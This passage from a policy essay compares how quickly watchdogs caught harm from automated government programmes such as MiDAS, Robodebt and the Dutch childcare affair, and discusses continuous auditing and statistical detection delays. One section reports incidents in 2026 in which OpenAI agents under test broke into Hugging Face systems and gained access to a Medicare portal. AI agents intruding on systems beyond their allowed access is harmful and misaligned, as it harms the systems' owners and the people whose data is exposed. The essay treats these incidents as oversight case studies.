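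Other experiments suggest that models respond well to a penalty only when someone tells them how it affects them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offered models a choice of truthful and misleading reports. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, so an audit rule that rewarded honesty produced honest reports. The models chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. In a cooperation game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish others raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents.

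Penalties can change a model more reliably during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to earn points from an automated scorer, and the models learned to win points without giving better answers. Some invented details about nonexistent companies and laws. The researchers then audited a random share of the answers with a more reliable scorer and penalized the models for undeserved points.

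Auditing 20% of answers with light fines improved quality more than auditing 2% with heavy ones, although the simplest economic theory says the two should work equally well if the expected cost is the same. Rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than none. There was also an early sign that models facing a predictable audit rule learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered an audit.

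This suggests that something like deterrence can work on an AI system, but only through frequent feedback while it is learning. A report published two or three years later can't provide that, and by then the supplier may have retired the model. The report could still help the supplier train or test the next one. Timing can matter after training too. In simulated markets, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that AI merchants did more harm under a rule that punished them only once complaints crossed a threshold, because they kept making sales between alarms. A rule that lowered their reputation for every excess complaint worked better.

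So in an AI-run office, deterrence mostly has to work through people. The department could make one named official answer for wrongful refusals whatever caused them, including a supplier's update. Years before any auditor arrived, that official would have a strong reason to keep good records and to test each new model version on old applications before using it. But the official would need to know that an update was coming. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time, and had failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked.

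## How long did watchdogs take in real cases?

The delays discussed so far come from an invented benefits office and assumed values. Seven real cases have enough recorded dates to show how long watchdogs took. Three are older automated programmes that harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, though none used AI agents. Two are recent reviews by federal watchdogs, and two are incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026.

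The timeline for each case gives the dates when the problem started, when an outsider first warned about it publicly, when the first official report came out, and when the problem was corrected. Days are counted from the start of the problem. Where only the month of an event is clear, the 15th is used, so the count can be a few weeks off.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

On 1 October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. It compared people's benefits with the wages their employers had reported, going back six years. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent the person a questionnaire, decided by fixed rules whether there had been fraud, and demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the benefit. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

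According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, people who did not reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post, were found guilty by default. Some questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The form asked people why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and the software treated the answer "I needed the money" as intentional fraud, even if the person had denied lying.

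Some of the conflicts arose because employers often reported a worker's pay for a whole quarter, and the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a woman who started a job on 14 February 2014. The software spread her pay back to the beginning of January, so she seemed to have claimed benefits while working. The state wanted more than $11,000 from her, most of it penalties, until a judge dismissed the fraud claim.

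The state later reviewed its fraud findings. In a first batch of 22,427 cases, reviewers overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). In the completed review, they reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made, or about 34,000, as Michigan Public (2017) reported. The review covered 49,910 people in all. In August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

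Employees took part in many of these decisions. The computer made nearly two-thirds of the unappealed findings by the review's count, but the agency estimated that only about 15% of all findings were automatic in the sense used in a lawsuit against it. The two figures are evidently based on different definitions of automation. Whether an employee or the computer decided a case may not have mattered much to claimants, because employees followed the same fixed rules as the software.

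The people MiDAS accused were the first to object, and calls to the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group in Detroit, increased after the system started. The earliest public warning with a clear date is a lawsuit by the centre and others, which Michigan Public (2015) reported on 22 April 2015 (day 568). Metro Times published an investigation on 1 July in which judges, lawyers and agency employees said that false accusations had become more frequent. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions on 28 August 2015 (day 696), about four months after news of the lawsuit, according to a later ruling in the same court, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

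The main official reports came too late to prompt this decision. The US Labor Department reported on 13 November 2015, day 773, that the state's practices violated federal law. Michigan's Auditor General published an audit of the computer system on 5 February 2016, day 857, and another audit that April. The April audit gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to consider evidence properly and to tell people why it was accusing them.

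The auditors still deserve some credit. In a July 2015 memorandum, a month before the agency turned off automatic decisions, they criticised its handling of undeliverable mail. This fault was important because the system treated people who did not reply as guilty. The agency also knew it was being audited, which may have encouraged it to act. But the memorandum did not address how the software decided who was guilty.

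Two other records could have revealed the problem sooner. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. An official who had tallied fraud appeal results every month would have had good reason to stop the system long before the audit came out.

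Another clue in the state's accounts was the growth in penalties and interest from people accused of fraud. The money went into a special fund and rose from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some of that growth may have come before MiDAS. Legislators could also have seen it as good news, since better fraud detection would also bring in more penalties. In December 2016, the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

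### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Like MiDAS, it averaged people's income over periods when they might not have worked. The government spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving welfare.

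Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns them $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 without work. They correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights, but they seem to have hidden $13,000.

The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 85%. Averaging alone could not lawfully prove any debt, even if some of these people had been overpaid.

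Recipients, community lawyers, frontline staff and journalists warned about the scheme, and by December 2016, about day 519, their complaints were national news. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in April 2017, about day 640. According to BTW Media, the investigation found problems including poor communication, a system that was hard to use, and inadequate care for vulnerable people. Fixing these faults would have made the debt letters clearer, but the government would still have had no lawful way to prove the debts.

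The scheme continued for another 31 months. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government accepted that it could not lawfully establish a debt by averaging alone, and agreed to court orders against it. The first class action began the same month, and the government settled it a year later, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published the fullest official account on 7 July 2023, about eight years after the scheme started. It lists government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. More frequent audits would have done little to help, because the government already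 had the warnings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit to parents who use childcare. From 2013 it used a statistical model to select applications for extra checks, and a special team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud. Officials sometimes stopped the benefit for all of an agency's customers. They also demanded full repayment, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes such as a missing signature. An early estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Officials used several methods to select people and demand money, so no single error rate applies to all the cases.

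Parents and a lawyer representing them were challenging these decisions by about 2014. The Dutch National Ombudsman published the first official report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), on 9 August 2017. It criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families, a tiny fraction of the eventual total. Journalists at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw then uncovered much more of the affair.

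For years, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, agreed with the tax office that a parent who had broken a condition must repay the full benefit. It changed its position in October 2019, about six years after the practices began. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

An auditor who checked the repayment demands against the law, as the courts then interpreted it, might have found that many complied. The affair resulted partly from a harsh law and partly from drift. Complaints were useful because parents could object that the outcome was unjust even if it was lawful.

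In all three programmes, the people who lost money raised the alarm before auditors did. Lawyers, journalists and ombudsmen then used individual complaints to show a pattern. Courts helped end the unlawful practice in Australia but protected the one in the Netherlands for years. The time from the first public warning to a correction was about four months in Michigan, almost three years in Australia, and about five years in the Netherlands.

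### Two federal reviews

Two recent reviews show why one watchdog can warn the public in three months while another needs more than a year.

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) looks at the systems through which the Treasury Department makes most federal payments, and at two DOGE employees who had access to them. It covers 20 January to 11 April 2025 and came out on 28 April 2026, 382 days after that period ended and 463 days after it began. GAO started the audit in March 2025, before the period ended, so almost none of the delay came from waiting for an audit to begin.

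One of the employees had direct access for about a week and could view and copy data in three systems. For up to a day, the employee could also change data in one of them because an administrator had misunderstood a request. GAO found no sign of any changes. But on 30 January, the employee emailed DOGE staff at another agency, without permission, an unencrypted file with the names of more than 350 people and the payments made to them.

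The employee resigned on 6 February, before the audit started. Officials later found the email when they examined the employee's laptop. The bureau checked daily reports of emails containing personal information, but these left out messages to other federal agencies. Treasury disclosed the email in March 2025, in sworn statements for lawsuits over DOGE's access. The lawsuits therefore made the most serious known incident public 13 months before GAO's report.

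GAO also explained why it had happened. It tested 14 security controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five. For example, the employee had never signed the bureau's security rules. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and did not take a clear position on the others.

GAO finished its work on security controls, but its findings about access remained preliminary because the other employee had no account and instead asked staff to open systems and show the data on their screens. The logs recorded the staff's activity but not who else viewed the screens, so the bureau cannot provide a full list of the systems the employee saw. GAO tried to contact both former employees but had received no reply. It plans a second report, but the extra time will not help it recover viewing records that were never made.

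On 14 October 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began reviewing two AI chat tools that doctors and other staff use for tasks such as drafting notes about patients. After 93 days, 24 of them lost to the government shutdown, the office published a four-page warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The office said the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), came out on 11 June 2026, 240 days after the review began.

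The difference arose mainly because the early warning made a much simpler claim. The inspectors had to establish whether the health service had a process, and its managers could tell them in interviews that it did not. GAO had to reconstruct what particular people had done on particular days. The managers at Veterans Affairs were also still in their jobs and willing to talk.

The inspector general also published the warning before finishing the review, and exempted it from the usual reporting standard. Inspectors finished analyzing evidence for the full report on 5 February, but publication took another 126 days, including time for the department to read and comment on a draft. The inspectors used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, one of the chat tools under review, to go through interview transcripts and documents. That may have saved time, although they still had to check its output against the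 originals.

The comparison makes the inspector general look faster than it was, because GAO's 463 days are counted from the events and the inspector general's 93 days from the start of its review, after staff had begun using the chat tools. Measured from the start of each review, GAO took about 13 months, and the inspector general took three months to issue the warning and eight to issue the full report.

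The warning prompted the department to quickly add a patient safety representative to a committee on AI and plan an AI category in the system where staff report medical errors. A patient safety official had asked for that category in 2025, but nobody had made a formal decision. The department expects to finish carrying out the recommendations in April 2027, about 18 months after the review began.

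Neither document shows whether the chat tools had harmed a patient. The error reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and a search for any mention of AI found none. That is weak evidence of safety, because staff had no AI category to choose and the department could not tell which medical notes a chat tool had written. In a study the inspector general cites, AI summaries of medical information contained false statements at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors could have affected a patient's care.

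### Two incidents with OpenAI's agents

Investigators can work much faster when software has recorded almost everything. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

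By 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, had published reports on the incident. That was day 46, a tenth of the time GAO needed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also examines what the agents were apparently trying to achieve. By contrast, Treasury's records could not show which screens one visitor had looked at.

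These detailed records were not what first revealed the attack, though, because the victim disclosed it four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI is also a private company that chose to publish, and an agency with equally good logs might not release them.

The Australian government took longer to learn of the other incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later, depending on the day in June. These dates do not show whether the access went unnoticed for most of that time or somebody noticed it early and was slow to report it. Either way, even the best possible log would not have helped the government until it had a reason to investigate.

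The Hugging Face case is encouraging for AI-run agencies because their agents could leave similar records of every decision. If someone suspected that a rule was faulty, and the agency had kept the logs and had to hand them over, an inspector general could reconstruct the rule in weeks rather than months.

### Inspections or complaints?

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a well-known paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways legislators find out about such problems. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through methods such as audits and routine hearings. In a "fire alarm", Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agency decisions, complain about them, and seek help from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

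McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress had sensible reasons to prefer fire alarms, though many scholars at the time thought so little patrolling meant Congress neglected oversight. On patrol, a member spends many hours looking at decisions that harmed nobody and gets little credit from voters. With a fire alarm, citizens do most of the searching, courts and agencies settle many of the complaints, and the member can take credit for helping with the rest.

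They also argued that fire alarms often work better. A patrol covers only a sample, so it can miss a violation. Laws are also often vague, so an inspector may not recognise a violation until somebody explains why a decision is wrong. The Dutch parents did this when they complained about decisions that the highest court still considered lawful.

The three older programmes support the argument about who notices a problem first, but offer less support for the idea that complaints are enough. Complaints took almost two years to stop MiDAS and more than four to stop Robodebt. Complaints are useful only if somebody has to act on them, and the Ombudsman who responded to those about Robodebt could not order the government to stop.

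Relying on complaints also favours people who are organised and can afford a lawyer. McCubbins and Schwartz acknowledged this, noting that Congress had created bodies such as the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for poor people, to help them press their claims. Michigan provided advocates for people in benefit disputes, but Metro Times reported that claimants lost access to this help once the state accused them of fraud.

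An agency with few employees would lose an important source of complaints. Michigan cut its unemployment agency's staff by about a third when it introduced MiDAS, although some remaining employees still spoke to Metro Times. According to the court, one of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly to change an "Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Those reluctant employees were the people most likely to object to a false accusation.

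The public would probably still complain about some kinds of mistakes if AI ran an agency. A person who gets a false demand for $11,000 can tell that something is wrong without an inside source. The people MiDAS accused produced most of the evidence against it, and an AI-run office that made the same mistake would probably hear from just as many people.

People would complain much less about harm they could not see. A patient may not know that an AI tool drafted a medical note, let alone that it left something out. The people in the Treasury file had no way to know that somebody had emailed their names and payments to another agency. People who receive too much money may notice, but they have little reason to report it. In the invented benefits office, applicants would know they had been refused but not know about the payslip rule behind the refusals.

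An office could also automate how it handles complaints. If the software that refuses an application also reviews the complaint, it may repeat the mistake and record the complaint as resolved. The lawyer for the woman whom MiDAS accused told the judge that no person had considered her appeal to the agency. Her case ended well because she could take it to a judge outside the agency.

Congress could keep complaints useful as a warning by requiring an AI-run agency to tell people when software had decided their case and why, let them appeal to a human outside the agency, and publish how many appeals succeed. In Michigan, the success rate of appeals alone would have been a strong warning. Complaint procedures probably won't be enough for harm that victims cannot see, so Congress would also need more routine audits.

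### The cases nobody found

All seven of these cases became public, so they cannot show how often drift goes undetected. They also make watchdogs look faster than they are, because they leave out cases that nobody has noticed.

Suppose 100 offices start to drift in the same year, and each year watchdogs have a 20% chance of finding the problem in each office where it is still undetected. Within five years they would find it in about 67 offices, taking 2.6 years on average. A researcher who studied only those offices would conclude that detection takes 2.6 years. The true average for all 100 is five years, because the problems in the other 33 take more than five years to find.

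The sample probably also exaggerates the importance of complaints. MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch tax office all demanded money from people, the kind of harm most likely to produce complaints. If an office approved people who did not qualify, or wrote slightly worse medical notes, the problem might go unnoticed until an audit, or might never be found.

Relying on famous cases creates a bias in the opposite direction, toward long-lasting problems. Robodebt and the Dutch affair are well known partly because they lasted so long and hurt so many people. When an auditor finds a faulty rule in its second month and a manager corrects it that week, there is no royal commission to publicize it. The typical problem that watchdogs do find may therefore end much sooner than these did.

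An audit office could estimate how many cases it misses by choosing some programmes at random, including ones with clean records and no complaints, and examining them thoroughly. If it found serious drift in five of 50, overseers would have a rough idea of how much they were missing elsewhere. Auditors could also submit invented applications with known correct answers and count the wrong decisions. Both methods take staff away from programmes that already look risky. Random audits would also need support from Congress, which orders nearly all of GAO's work.

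### The seven timelines

The numbers in brackets are days from the start. For Veterans Affairs, the count starts when the review opened, because staff were already using the tools by then. A dash marks a step without a clear date.

| Case | Start | First outside warning | First official or independent report | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | 1 October 2013 | Lawsuit, 22 April 2015 (568) | US Labor Department, 13 November 2015 (773) | Automatic decisions end, 28 August 2015 (696) |
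| Robodebt | July 2015 | Recipients, lawyers and journalists, December 2016 (about 519) | Ombudsman, April 2017 (about 640) | Scheme ends, November 2019 (about 1,584) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | Parents and their lawyer, about 2014 (about 1 year) | Ombudsman, 9 August 2017 (about 4 years) | Court changes its position, October 2019 (about 6 years) |
| Treasury payment systems | 20 January 2025 | Lawsuits, February 2025 (about 26) | GAO, 28 April 2026 (463) | Controls still incomplete at publication |
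| Veterans Affairs chat tools | 14 October 2025 | Inspector general's early warning, 15 January 2026 (93) | Inspector general's full report, 11 June 2026 (240) | Due April 2027 (about 548) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 (5) | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, by 26 August 2026 (46) | OpenAI starts to contain the agents, 20 July 2026 (9) |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Report to the government, 10 September 2026 (72 to 101) | – | – |

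## What is continuous auditing, and what has it achieved?

In continuous auditing, auditors use software to test an organisation's records at or near the time the organisation makes them. Auditors first examined the benefits office's refused applications 23 months after the payslip rule began, but software could have checked each day's refusals that night. Companies have experimented with such tests since about 1990, and some governments now use them, mostly on payments and purchases. The tests have helped auditors stop some bad purchases before the government signed a contract. They are much less useful for showing whether an agency treats people as the law intends.

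### How the idea developed

As companies moved their accounts from paper to computers, auditors lost their paper trail. One early answer was the embedded audit module, a section of code inside an accounting program that saves information for auditors while the program runs. For example, a module in a payment program could copy every payment above $10,000 to a file for the auditors. Groomer and Murthy demonstrated such modules in a database in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, first published in 1989) and gave auditors a way to look up what the modules had saved.

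Adding code to a large system can slow it down, and the system's owners may object. AT&T Bell Laboratories tried a less intrusive method for AT&T's internal auditors, which Vasarhelyi and Halper described in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (2018), a reprint of a 1991 paper. The auditors' workstation received copies of reports that the company's computers already produced, pulled out the important figures, and compared them with what the auditors expected. According to Vasarhelyi's *CPAS/CCM experiences* (1996), tests that auditors would normally run once a year could then run every day.

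The team tried the system on two very large financial systems. The hardest part was finding out what to test, because knowledge of how the systems should behave was scattered among manuals, charts, managers and auditors. Vasarhelyi admits that the team did very little to validate the rules it built in, so a faulty rule could set off an alarm even when the bill was correct.

In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (originally from 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2018) report on a pilot in the US internal IT audit department of Siemens, the German engineering company. Their software could read but not change data in the company's business system. It tested controls, the settings and procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that nobody may both order goods and approve the payment for them. They concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of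 an auditor's work can be turned into formal rules. But they had to redesign some audit procedures to separate the parts that software could handle from the rest.

Siemens later announced a much larger project, which would analyse purchasing data from 1,300 business units in 190 countries, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008). An executive at ACL, which sells software for this purpose, claimed that such monitoring might have prevented Siemens's corruption scandal. That is doubtful, because a bribe can look like an ordinary fee for a consultant approved by the right manager.

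Automated tests were fairly common in business by 2006. Half of the firms that responded to a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that year used some kind of continuous auditing, according to *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018), though that could include firms with only one or two automated tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous auditing as one option for companies that develop AI.

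### How a test works

The table shows a hypothetical test of the benefits office's refusals. In this example, caseworkers are supposed to write to applicants who leave out a payslip, but they forget about once a week.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Every night, the office's computer sends auditors a copy of the day's refusals and letters | Some cases are missing from the copy |
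| Rule or model of normal behaviour | The software checks that a letter went out before each refusal for a missing payslip | The rule is out of date or misreads the law |
| Threshold | The auditors decide how many refusals without a letter should set off an alarm | A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one delays real ones |
| Exception | The software lists the refusals that failed the test | The list is too long for anyone to read |
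| Human review | An auditor opens the files and asks who authorised the change | The auditor is busy or accepts a poor explanation |
| Report | The auditor tells the department head | The department head does nothing |

Some tests use a fixed rule, such as a ban on paying the same invoice twice. Others need a model of normal behaviour, because the right figure changes from day to day. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a telephone company that receives call records on tape and combines an average of 2.3 tapes into each dataset. If the ratio of tapes to datasets usually stays between 1.8 and 2.8, a figure well outside that range is worth investigating.

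A single average can hide a problem, though. In the same example, the ratio is usually about 0.7 for small independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the large Bell companies. If an independent company's ratio jumped to 2, it would be almost three times its usual level but still look normal within the overall range. The benefits office's auditors might likewise need separate models for self-employed applicants, who often have no payslips, and for employees, who usually do.

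The alarms also have to go to the right people, and Vasarhelyi recommends four levels. Minor alarms concern faults in the auditing system itself, and low-level alarms go to the managers who run the operation. Higher-level alarms go to auditors, who may start an investigation, and the most serious go to both auditors and top management. He thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the thresholds well at first, and would have to learn by using the system.

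### Who runs the tests, and how often?

Continuous monitoring uses much the same tests as continuous auditing, but the organisation's managers run them. According to *Continuous Auditing* (2015), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, auditors should also check whether the managers' monitoring works. Auditors may design a test and hand it over to managers, but they should not stay responsible for it, because they would then be auditing their own work.

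This difference can determine whether outsiders ever hear of a problem. If the supervisor who introduced the payslip rule also ran the test on refusals, he or she would receive the alarm and could change the threshold or ignore the result. An inspector general who ran the same test could report the result to the department head and Congress.

Both methods can run at intervals rather than constantly. The IIA suggests that an organisation might look for duplicate payments daily, test its payroll every pay period, examine company card purchases monthly, and check quarterly whether its computers have the latest security fixes. The right frequency depends on the risk, how often new records arrive, and how well managers already watch the activity.

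Frequent reports also differ from continuous audits. An agency that publishes its average processing time every week gives outsiders recent information, but possibly nobody has tested the cases behind the average. The payslip rule might even have improved the benefits office's weekly figures, just as it might have improved the results of an efficiency audit.

### Brazil's tests of government purchases

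Brazil's federal auditors use software to examine purchases before the government signs the contracts. In 2014, auditors at the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the executive branch's internal auditor, built a program called Alice to read tender notices, which invite companies to bid. Until then, the CGU had examined a notice in advance only if someone complained or an auditor happened to choose it. It usually audited purchases during or after the contract, when recovering money could require long and expensive legal proceedings.

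In *Alice*, three CGU auditors describe how the system works (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022). Every day, Alice collects new purchases from the main federal purchasing websites and the official gazette. It can run 40 tests on them, including text searches for terms that restrict competition and comparisons with other databases. It then emails the results to the CGU and the buying agency.

For the riskiest purchases, Alice also opens an audit automatically. Auditors have eight days from the notice's publication to confirm or dismiss the warning, so the agency can often correct a mistake before the auction. This timing is the system's biggest advantage over an ordinary audit, because changing a tender notice is much easier than cancelling a contract after the supplier has started work.

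The CGU says that Alice caused agencies to suspend or cancel R$9.7 billion (about $1.8 billion at 5.3 reais to the dollar) of tenders with signs of fraud or error between 2019 and June 2022. Not all of this was saved, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and then buy the same goods. By the CGU's own method, the financial benefit from 2019 to 2022 was R$1.3 billion, according to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice Bid Contract and Notice Analyser*.

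More recent figures suggest proportionally smaller savings. Since 2024, Alice has led to 206 preventive audits of purchases worth R$25.57 billion, saving R$257 million, or about 1%, according to Nova Lei Licitação, a website on procurement law. All of these totals come from the CGU, which has an interest in showing that its system works.

In 2016, the CGU shared Alice with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), Brazil's counterpart to GAO. The TCU credited Alice with R$3.8 billion of benefits in 2019 alone, according to a study that Rocha and colleagues cite. Menezes's 2021 master's dissertation, *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção*, found about R$291 million of avoided spending from 2017 to 2020. The two figures may measure different things, but the first is about 13 times the second, so outsiders should be cautious about it.

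Menezes's study is the closest of these sources to an outside check, because she worked from the TCU's rulings, annual reports and other documents. She also found that Alice's warnings rarely led the TCU to hold officials responsible for fraud or corruption. Agencies usually corrected or cancelled the tender once the TCU contacted them. These corrections and cancellations protect public money, but they do not show how many of the tenders were corrupt and how many were only badly written.

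Auditors at the CGU got access to Alice in 2015, but each audit department could decide whether to use it. Some auditors worried that it would draw attention to the wrong tenders, and that compulsory audits left them no time to deal with its warnings. By 2018, Alice had fallen into disuse. The CGU concluded that the technology was adequate but that nobody had to follow a standard procedure for handling warnings. It redesigned the procedure and linked Alice to its audit management system. The large results began only after these changes.

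The TCU is now testing a version that uses AI language models to sort purchases into categories and find unusual prices. *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a slide presentation, describes a pilot with eight organisations. One department reported that in three hours its auditors could complete four investigations instead of one, and an audit court in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed overpricing through field inspections.

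The evidence is still thin. The presentation calls the results "validated", but the fourfold gain comes from a single department, and the TCU was still replacing informal comments with structured ratings. The slides also give a "success rate" of 70–75%, but not the number of suspected irregularities that turned out to be real. On one slide, the rate refers to how the system reads documents.

### Three US programmes

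The US government has used faster kinds of testing and reporting too, but they resemble continuous auditing less than Brazil's system does.

The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, required GAO to report on the spending within 90 days and then every two months for a year. Ordinary auditors produced these reports, not automated tests. In the first, published on 25 June 2020, GAO reported that by the end of April the government had sent almost 1.1 million relief payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to dead people. The count came from the inspector general who oversees tax administration, so GAO did not have to rely on figures from the agency that had sent the money.

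The report appeared about ten weeks after the first payments, much sooner than a normal audit. GAO urged Congress to give the Treasury Department the full federal death records to help it stop payments to dead people. Congress passed a law to do so in December 2020, but the Treasury's access began only in December 2023, three and a half years after the report.

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that Congress created in 2020, opened an analytics centre in 2021. In January 2023 the committee reported that it had reviewed more than 33 million applications to two programmes for small businesses and found 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers behind $5.4 billion of loans and grants. The Social Security Administration had provided an independent check by comparing the numbers with its own records. A mismatch can come from a typing error, so the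 total is not a count of proven fraud.

That review was a large search of past records, covering applications from April 2020 to October 2022. Much of the money had gone out more than two years before the review. If the government had run the same comparison before each payment, it could have held the suspicious applications until somebody checked them.

The third programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, helps civilian agencies find weaknesses in their own networks. Because agencies test themselves, it is continuous monitoring. A directive that took full effect in April 2023 requires them to search for devices on their networks every seven days and scan those devices for known weaknesses every 14 days.

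In 2020 GAO reviewed the programme at three agencies. The agencies thought it had improved their knowledge of their networks, but none had met all the main requirements, and the tools did not count their hardware accurately. A scan cannot find a weakness in a computer that is missing from the hardware list. Auditors who rely on an agency's data feed could likewise miss whatever the feed leaves out, so they need to check the feed as well as the exceptions.

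GAO does not appear to test agencies' records continuously. In March, GAO (2026) listed ten uses of AI in its own work, five of them in operation. One helps auditors search the results of audits of organisations that receive federal money, and others sort public comments or extract information from documents. These tools could speed up an audit once it has begun, but GAO does not describe any of them as regular testing of an agency's records.

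### Why daily tests can take months

A test that runs every day can still take months to detect drift. Refusals rise and fall for reasons unrelated to drift, so one bad day proves little, and the software has to collect evidence over time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for combining this evidence, called the cumulative sum.

Each day, the software calculates how likely that day's figures would be if the office had drifted, and how likely they would be if it had not. It divides the first number by the second, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running score that never falls below zero. Before the office drifts, the daily results are negative on average, so the score stays low. Once drift begins, they are positive on average, and the score climbs until it crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm.

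Let G be the mean number of days between false alarms, and K the average amount that each day of drift adds to the score. To keep false alarms down to one every G days, the threshold has to be roughly ln(G), the natural logarithm of G. The mean delay is then about

ln(G) / K.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no other method can do much better in the worst case. If auditors accept one false alarm a year, G is 365 and ln(G) is 5.9, so the delay is about 30 days if K is 0.2 and 295 days if K is 0.02.

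K depends on what the software tests and how many cases it receives. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week and normally refuses 200 of them, and the payslip rule adds ten wrongful refusals a week. A test that measures only the refusal rate has a K of about 0.044 a day, so it would take about 134 days to detect the change. By then, about 190 households would have lost their benefit. In an office with a tenth as many applications, the same test would take more than three and a half years, longer than the wait for an auditor who comes every two years.

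The test in the earlier table would work much faster. If refusals without a letter rose from one a week to ten, K would be about 2, and the software would detect the change in about three days. Choosing the right test saves far more time than running a poor one more often. Checking the refusal rate every hour, for example, would barely help, because new evidence arrives only with new applications.

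These delays are estimates for favourable conditions. The formula assumes that auditors know what normal figures look like and roughly how drift would change them. A recession could raise the refusal rate without any drift, for example by bringing in applicants who do not understand the rules. Gradual drift would also take longer to detect, because the early weeks would add little to the score.

Even so, 134 days is much shorter than the 23 months that passed before auditors examined the payslip refusals. But an alarm only starts the human review, and the office keeps refusing people until an auditor confirms the problem and someone with authority corrects it.

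### When there are too many exceptions

One false alarm a year is easy to handle, but a large agency might need hundreds or thousands of tests for its offices and programmes. The table assumes 1,000 independent tests and three hours to investigate each alarm, which is how long an investigation took the TCU's department before it used the new tool.

| Mean time between false alarms in each test | Mean delay if K = 0.2 | Mean delay if K = 0.02 | False alarms a day from 1,000 tests | Hours of work a day |
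|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 days | 170 days | 33 | 100 |
| 1 year | 30 days | 295 days | 2.7 | 8 |
| 10 years | 41 days | 410 days | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If each test gave one false alarm a month, the agency would need more than 12 people working eight hours every day to dismiss them. If each gave one every ten years, an auditor could deal with them in under an hour a day. Lowering the false alarm rate this far would add only 24 days to the delay for a test with strong evidence, but eight months for a test with weak evidence. For tests with weak evidence, auditors would therefore have to choose between late alarms and many false ones.

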